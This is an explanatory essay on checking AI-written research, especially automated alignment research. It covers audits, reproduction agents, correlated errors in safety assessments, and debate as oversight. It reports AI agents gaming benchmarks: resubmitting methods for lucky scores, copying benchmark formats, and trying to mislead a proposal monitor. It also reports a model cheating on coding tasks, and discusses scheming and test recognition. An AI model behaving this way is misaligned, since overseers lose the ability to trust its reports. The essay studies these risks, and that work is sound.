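Audits can also deter authors from submitting unsound papers, if the penalty is large enough. If the venue audits 59 of 1,000 papers, the penalty has to be about 16 times what an author gains by getting away with an unsound paper, or 33 times if audits find half of all faults. 机器之心 reports that arXiv now bans authors for a year if their paper contains clear evidence that they did not check a model's output, such as invented references.

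The money and time needed depend on the check. Rerunning one result from each of 59 papers would cost about $720 at *RECLAIM*'s average of $12.21 per attempt. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, so 59 would take roughly 150 to 185 hours at that rate.

### The cost of writing and the cost of checking

Ma argues that language models have made plausible papers easy to write without making them comparably easy to check. Better models may not solve this, because some authors will use less reliable ones as long as venues reward plausible papers. An author also writes a paper once, while every reader who wants to rely on it may have to check it again.

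Venues already have more papers than they can easily handle. TMLR's submissions tripled in a year, according to 机器之心. If its volunteers' total time stayed the same, the time per paper would have fallen by two-thirds. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who was also reviewing for the conference, so these papers added reviewing work without adding reviewers.

One reply is that models make checking cheaper too. An attempted rerun in *RECLAIM* cost little more than the roughly $9 that Zhang and colleagues spent on each agent-written paper. Agents can also check many papers at once. In a 19-day event after ICML 2026, 1,221 participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 accepted papers. They worked claim by claim and published logbooks for an automated judge to check, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*.

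Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim and 266 were fully reproduced. At least one claim was false or contested in 23% of the papers, a group that may overlap with the 51%. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem and code that used a different loss function from the paper's theory. But different teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and some claimed refutations turned out to be wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues say the organisers rechecked every claimed refutation.

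Agents have made possible problems much easier to find, but people still have to work out which ones are real. That is a smaller job than checking every paper from scratch, though it grows with the number of papers and false alarms. How much work this saves also depends on what the software checks. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) had automated reviewers read 37 papers by older research systems. The reviewers accepted ten, but human experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations of those ten.

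Venues could make checking easier by requiring authors to submit their files. Of the 687 NeurIPS papers whose files *RECLAIM*'s software could classify, only 33% released the code, data and trained models needed for the easiest kind of rerun. Missing files create extra work, though the agents' lower success rate without code may partly reflect harder papers. An author who has run the experiments can usually supply the files with much less effort than a reviewer would need to reconstruct them.

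## Verifying alignment research done by AI

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and developers hope to have AI do much of this research. A reviewer can rerun an AI agent's new training method to check whether it makes a model lie less often in a test, but that can't establish that the model will be honest once people depend on it. Somebody has to judge that, often from a written argument, and the argument's polish can affect their judgement.

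### Why developers want to automate it

The main reason to use AI for alignment research is speed. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that working out how to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely may take a huge amount of work, with little time to do it. If AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable while safety research depends on a small number of human experts, safety research will fall behind. He suggests aiming first for an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such an AI should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and could then help build one.

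A wrong result can do more harm in alignment research than in most fields. Carlsmith points out that a developer can try again if bad research spoils an ordinary training run. But if the flaw is in the argument that a dangerous model is safe, there may not be another chance.

As an invented example, suppose deploying a safe model brings a benefit of 1 and deploying a dangerous one does harm of 1,000. Deployment is then worthwhile on average only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A referee who is 95% sure that a paper on image classifiers is right can reasonably accept it, but being 95% sure that a model is safe would be far too low a standard for deploying it.

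### What can check each kind of work

Experiments with measurable results are the easiest to check. If an agent reports that its method makes a model less likely to flatter users, someone else can repeat the training and count the flattering responses. Carlsmith distinguishes work judged only by whether a number improved from ordinary experimental science, where researchers also have to interpret the results. He thinks people have a fairly good record of judging both.

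Software can check a formal proof, but in alignment research the hard part is often making sure that the theorem means what its author intended. For example, a theorem that a model will never deceive its users is useful only if it defines deception well.

Carlsmith's third category is conceptual research, which neither experiments nor formal methods can settle by the time somebody has to judge it. Examples are a plan for supervising AI systems that don't exist yet and an argument that a set of tests covers every dangerous behaviour. Einstein's theory of relativity took a lot of abstract thought, but it falls outside this category because physicists could test its predictions.

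People have a poor record of judging conceptual research. Philosophers still disagree about very old questions, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Polish can probably mislead reviewers most here, because a conceptual paper gives them few artifacts to check and little to judge besides the argument and how it is written.

### How a convincing safety assessment could be wrong

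*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes in detail how this could go wrong. It considers a plan in which AI agents help decide whether a more capable successor is safe. If the successor is judged safe, the developer deploys it, and it helps assess the next one.

Each round combines many research results into an overall safety assessment, in this case an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it.

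The argument starts from tasks with no clear criteria for success. Some of these are still easy to judge. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't state the rule they use. On other tasks, people make systematic errors, so asking more people does not help. In the nineteenth century, for example, most physicists believed without good evidence that light travelled through a substance called the aether.

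A safety assessment depends on at least two of the harder kind of task. Researchers have to take an indirect measure, such as a model's honesty in a test, and judge how much it reveals about the model's behaviour elsewhere, because they can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They also have to combine many results whose errors may be related.

If people judge these tasks wrongly, an agent trained on their judgements will learn the same mistakes, and human reviewers are unlikely to notice them. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, as experiments and Einstein's theory eventually did with the aether. In alignment research, the later evidence might be the behaviour of a dangerous model that somebody has already deployed. A developer could therefore build a persuasive but badly wrong safety assessment from persuasive studies, even though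 no person or AI intended harm.

The plan also repeats the risk with every new agent. If each round has a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous agent, which is an invented figure, the chance that at least one of ten rounds does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

or 18%.

Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than measurements, and two of its premises are open to question. One is that people's judgement is systematically wrong on the tasks that matter. The history of science shows that experts can all be wrong together, but it doesn't show how often they would be wrong about a safety assessment.

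Developers also can't learn safely from their mistakes, though they can learn something because models misbehave in minor ways first. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning. They also cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Many errors of this sort are still relatively easy to find. But experience with minor misbehaviour will help only if dangerous misbehaviour resembles it.

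### Ten studies that share an assumption

The argument about combining results is the easiest to make precise, because the earlier formula for correlated errors applies directly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong.

Suppose each of the ten papers estimates how far the agent is from being dangerous, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the estimates average 1 unit on the safe side and there is no other evidence, the chance that the agent is dangerous depends on *r*, the correlation between the papers' errors.

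| Correlation (*r*) | Error variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent papers | Chance the agent is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 7.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 13% |

Under the 0.1% deployment limit from the earlier example, a developer who treated the papers as independent would deploy the agent. But at a correlation of 0.4, the risk is 7.0%, which is 70 times the limit. This can happen even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly. Ninety more papers of the same kind would lower the risk only to 5.8%.

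The 0.4 figure is a rough estimate of the correlation between two automated reviewers scoring the same papers. The correlation between alignment studies could be much lower or higher, and it can change suddenly. Studies that assume a model cannot interfere with its own training might have unrelated errors for years, then all fail together when a model learns to interfere. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These methods would help with known dependencies, but not with assumptions that nobody has noticed.

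### Does automation make this worse?

Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes that their colleagues miss. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons to expect more trouble from AI, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The first is optimisation pressure. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people miss. The earlier model of selection for approval supports this reasoning, but the experimental evidence is weaker. In the 2024 experiment on human feedback, wrong answers became more convincing, but the model in training usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The pressure may therefore be most harmful when agents can't determine the right answer during training, which is the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

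Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Machine-written papers already contain some odd errors. One apparently reported a running time as the overhead of a quantum circuit. Yet the agents that tackled unpublished research questions made the familiar mistakes of hand-picking data and overstating their conclusions. It is unclear whether reviewers miss the odd mistakes more often than the familiar ones. Planting both kinds in the same papers would be a simple way to find out.

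A third concern is that future safety research may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all. There is little evidence about this yet. People can rely on a formal proof that is too long to read if software has checked it and they understand the theorem, but no such software exists for an argument built on unfamiliar concepts. A developer could refuse to act on an argument that nobody understands, but that might cause a long delay.

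The last of the four reasons is that copies of one model share their weights and training data, so their research may be more correlated than the work of different people. The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which agents invented training methods to correct misbehaviour in language models. Of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, 98% used the same basic approach, as did 95% of their methods for reducing power seeking.

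The agents had read the same literature survey and could see each other's results, which would make people converge too. The best human idea for reducing deception used the same core mechanism as the best agent's idea. The study therefore shows that agents converge, but not that they converge more than human researchers would.

Bowkis and colleagues also mention the volume of research. The agents in the August study proposed 1,601 methods, more than people could check by rerunning them. A reviewer with that much to read will probably check each paper less carefully. But agents can keep complete logs and repeat experiments easily, which makes their measured results easier to check than most human work.

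### Using the checkable work to help check the rest

Carlsmith shares the concern about conceptual research but is more hopeful. He would automate experimental alignment research first, because he thinks people can judge it about as well as they judge physics or biology. Researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals directly and run experiments at the speed of a computer. Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at judging AI's work, because they want to automate other sciences.

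Automated researchers could then run many experiments on how to judge work that is harder to check. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know the subject can reach the same results with the model's help. They could also apply the planted-error method to conceptual work by putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and measuring which kinds of AI assistance let those people catch them.

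Carlsmith would examine the AI as well as its output. A manager who might miss a deliberately hidden bug can still rely on an employee's code if the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Researchers could train an AI on the easiest problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. This would not work if the AI deliberately behaved well only where people could check, so his plan also needs ways to detect or prevent such scheming.

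The plan seems sensible, but it still requires some conceptual judgement at the start. Carlsmith accepts that even the safety assessment for the first automated researcher is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people won't need much AI help for this. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of assessment is among the tasks that people judge worst. Experiments with planted mistakes would help settle the disagreement, but only to the extent that those mistakes resemble the ones researchers really overlook.

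### Assumptions inside experiments

In the online discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader objected that experiments depend on conceptual work too. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. In the reader's view, the researchers behind the shorter figure had measured how fast the chemicals drift out of the gap between cells and mistaken this for reabsorption. If so, repeating both experiments would reproduce both numbers without revealing the mistake.

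Alignment experiments could easily contain mistakes that a rerun would not reveal. For example, if a model lies less often in a test after some new training, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. A rerun would produce the same lower rate in both cases.

Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can check a claim, whatever kind of thinking produced it. If an AI suggested that the shorter figure measured something else, biologists could test the suggestion. The reader answered that such tests work only for mistakes somebody points out, and that people have no comparable way to verify an AI's report that a study is missing nothing. Carlsmith answered that other sciences face much the same difficulty, so it is no special reason to expect alignment research to be harder to automate.

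That answers Carlsmith's question, but it won't reassure a developer who has to decide next month whether to deploy and can't wait ten years, as biologists can, to discover a bad assumption.

The risk from a clean report is at least partly measurable. An experimenter could remove a necessary control or a stated assumption from sound studies and count how often an AI reviewer notices. The conference system at AAAI reported 45% of the planted errors that concerned a paper's significance. Suppose a reviewer detects bad assumptions at that rate, never raises a false alarm, and reads a batch of studies of which 30% rest on a bad assumption. Among the studies it clears, the share with a bad assumption is

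(0.3 × 0.55) / (0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7) = 0.19

or 19%.

### Teaching AI to do research that people can't

Joshua Clymer's post *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* responds to a related objection, which it calls the "garbage-in, garbage-out" concern and which the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth have raised. Developers want AI to make powerful AI safe because they don't know how to do it themselves. According to the objection, if they train the AI on their own judgements, it will repeat their bad ideas.

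This argument is convincing if the AI only imitates its trainers' opinions. But people often make discoveries their teachers could not have made, because they learned to test ideas and give up bad ones. An AI might learn the same habits from problems whose answers its trainers know and it does not, then use them on problems nobody has solved.

Researchers can't directly measure whether a skill learned on tasks people can grade has carried over to tasks nobody can grade. One critic of this kind of training points out that the AI might be able to tell which questions people can grade, and take care only with those. Preventing this might require hiding so much knowledge from the AI that it would be of little use as a researcher. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about substitute tasks. Training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design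 better ones, may teach it very little about honesty if those tests don't measure honesty well.

Reviewers can get some indirect evidence from finished research that the model has not seen. The shadow evaluations of July 2026 used such research, and the results were poor, but newer models may do better, so the test is worth repeating.

### Agents that corrected ten kinds of misbehaviour

Agents have been much more successful when a benchmark could grade their work. The August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, part of Anthropic's Fellows programme, covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each failure, the team picked a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

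Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could see each other's results before trying again. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

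(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The team combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If a method achieved half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, its overall score was zero. An agent therefore gained nothing by neglecting one benchmark to do well on the others.

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. Another benchmark stayed hidden from them completely. How far it differed from the visible ones depended on the failure:

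| Failure | What the agents' score came from | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Text adventure games and one other benchmark | Other games from the same collection |
| Privacy violation | Three privacy benchmarks | Another part of one of them, on European data protection law |
| Deception | Three parts of one honesty benchmark | A different deception benchmark |
| Following instructions hidden in data | Three tests based on prompts | An AI agent that uses tools |

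The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations that another model generated to provoke the misbehaviour, the chosen methods did better than no training in almost every comparison. These results are much better evidence than the visible scores, which the agents had been trying to raise.

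The complete system could still miss most of the possible improvement, though. In two tests of its design, it achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement on sycophancy.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

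The methods also lowered the model's score for following instructions for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Users may not be better off with a model that is more honest but worse at following instructions.

### What the agents wrote for their reviewers

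The study had several safeguards against misleading reports. Before each experiment, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the results. One automated monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another compared the paper with the code. A referee with only a manuscript can't make checks like these.

A later search of the agents' records found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts, the agent used training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some attempts involved more than one of these. In one case, the agent planned to stress in its description how generic its data was, to hide how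 closely the data matched a benchmark.

That agent deliberately used polish to get a banned method past a reviewer. None of the attempts to copy a format or trick the reviewer reached the top three for its failure. Still, the 2.4% figure covers only the cheating that the search found. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases and was also the model behind the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

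### What a better benchmark score shows

A higher score on a hidden test shows that the trained model behaves better in situations like those in the test. To conclude that the model is safe to deploy, a developer also has to assume that the test resembles real use and covers every serious failure. No benchmark score can confirm either assumption. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that their results may not extend to research without such scores, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

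When the agents worked to improve only one benchmark, the result did not carry over to other tests. Using several different benchmarks makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one, but they can still share an assumption.

The study also included an experiment closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this same audit, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

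Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later gave their study a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They dropped the word "reliably" and added that the Opus result does not directly apply to overall alignment. They had also written that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, but changed this to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because language models do some of the grading.

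Bowkis and colleagues cite an earlier study from 2026 in which agents also worked to improve results on a measure that people had chosen. They expect the risk to grow when agents start designing the measures themselves, because a flaw in a measure would affect all the later research that relies on it.

### Whether debate helps people judge

Researchers have proposed several methods, called scalable oversight, for using AI to help people judge work they can't easily check. In the best-known method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Researchers hope that a debater will expose the weak step in its opponent's argument, so that the judge has to assess only that step.

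The evidence on human judges is encouraging but weak. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements, picked regardless of which was true, accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

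Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so judges who gave up a mistaken belief and then guessed would account for more than half of the gain from debate. The reported percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67% for their final accuracy. The result suggests that debate can weaken a false belief, but it doesn't establish that it leads people to the truth. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

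AI judges did not benefit consistently from debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported a more favourable result for AI judges. On claims about COVID-19, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

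Carro and colleagues describe mixed results in earlier research too. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In some training experiments, the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Nearly all these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers could not otherwise count the mistakes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, which have no correct answer. This is closer to conceptual alignment research, but it means the study can measure only how persuasive the debaters were. If models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, debate will help when those beliefs are right and do harm when they are wrong.

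Debate also does little to address correlated evidence. Two debaters could argue about each of the ten imagined papers, and the judge could decide every dispute correctly yet overlook the assumption that all ten share. If the debaters are copies of one model, they may also share that assumption and never bring it up. Bowkis and colleagues note that existing debate methods treat a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain and related estimates.

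Automated reviewers could help by reading far more alignment papers than people can. However, authors and committee members at AAAI complained most often about the AI reviews' poor assessment of novelty and significance, and conceptual research needs similar judgements.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a direct test of AI tools that help reviewers find errors. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would look for them with AI assistance. Some of the errors should be false assumptions shared by the whole collection, because reviewers who assess one paper at a time could easily miss them.
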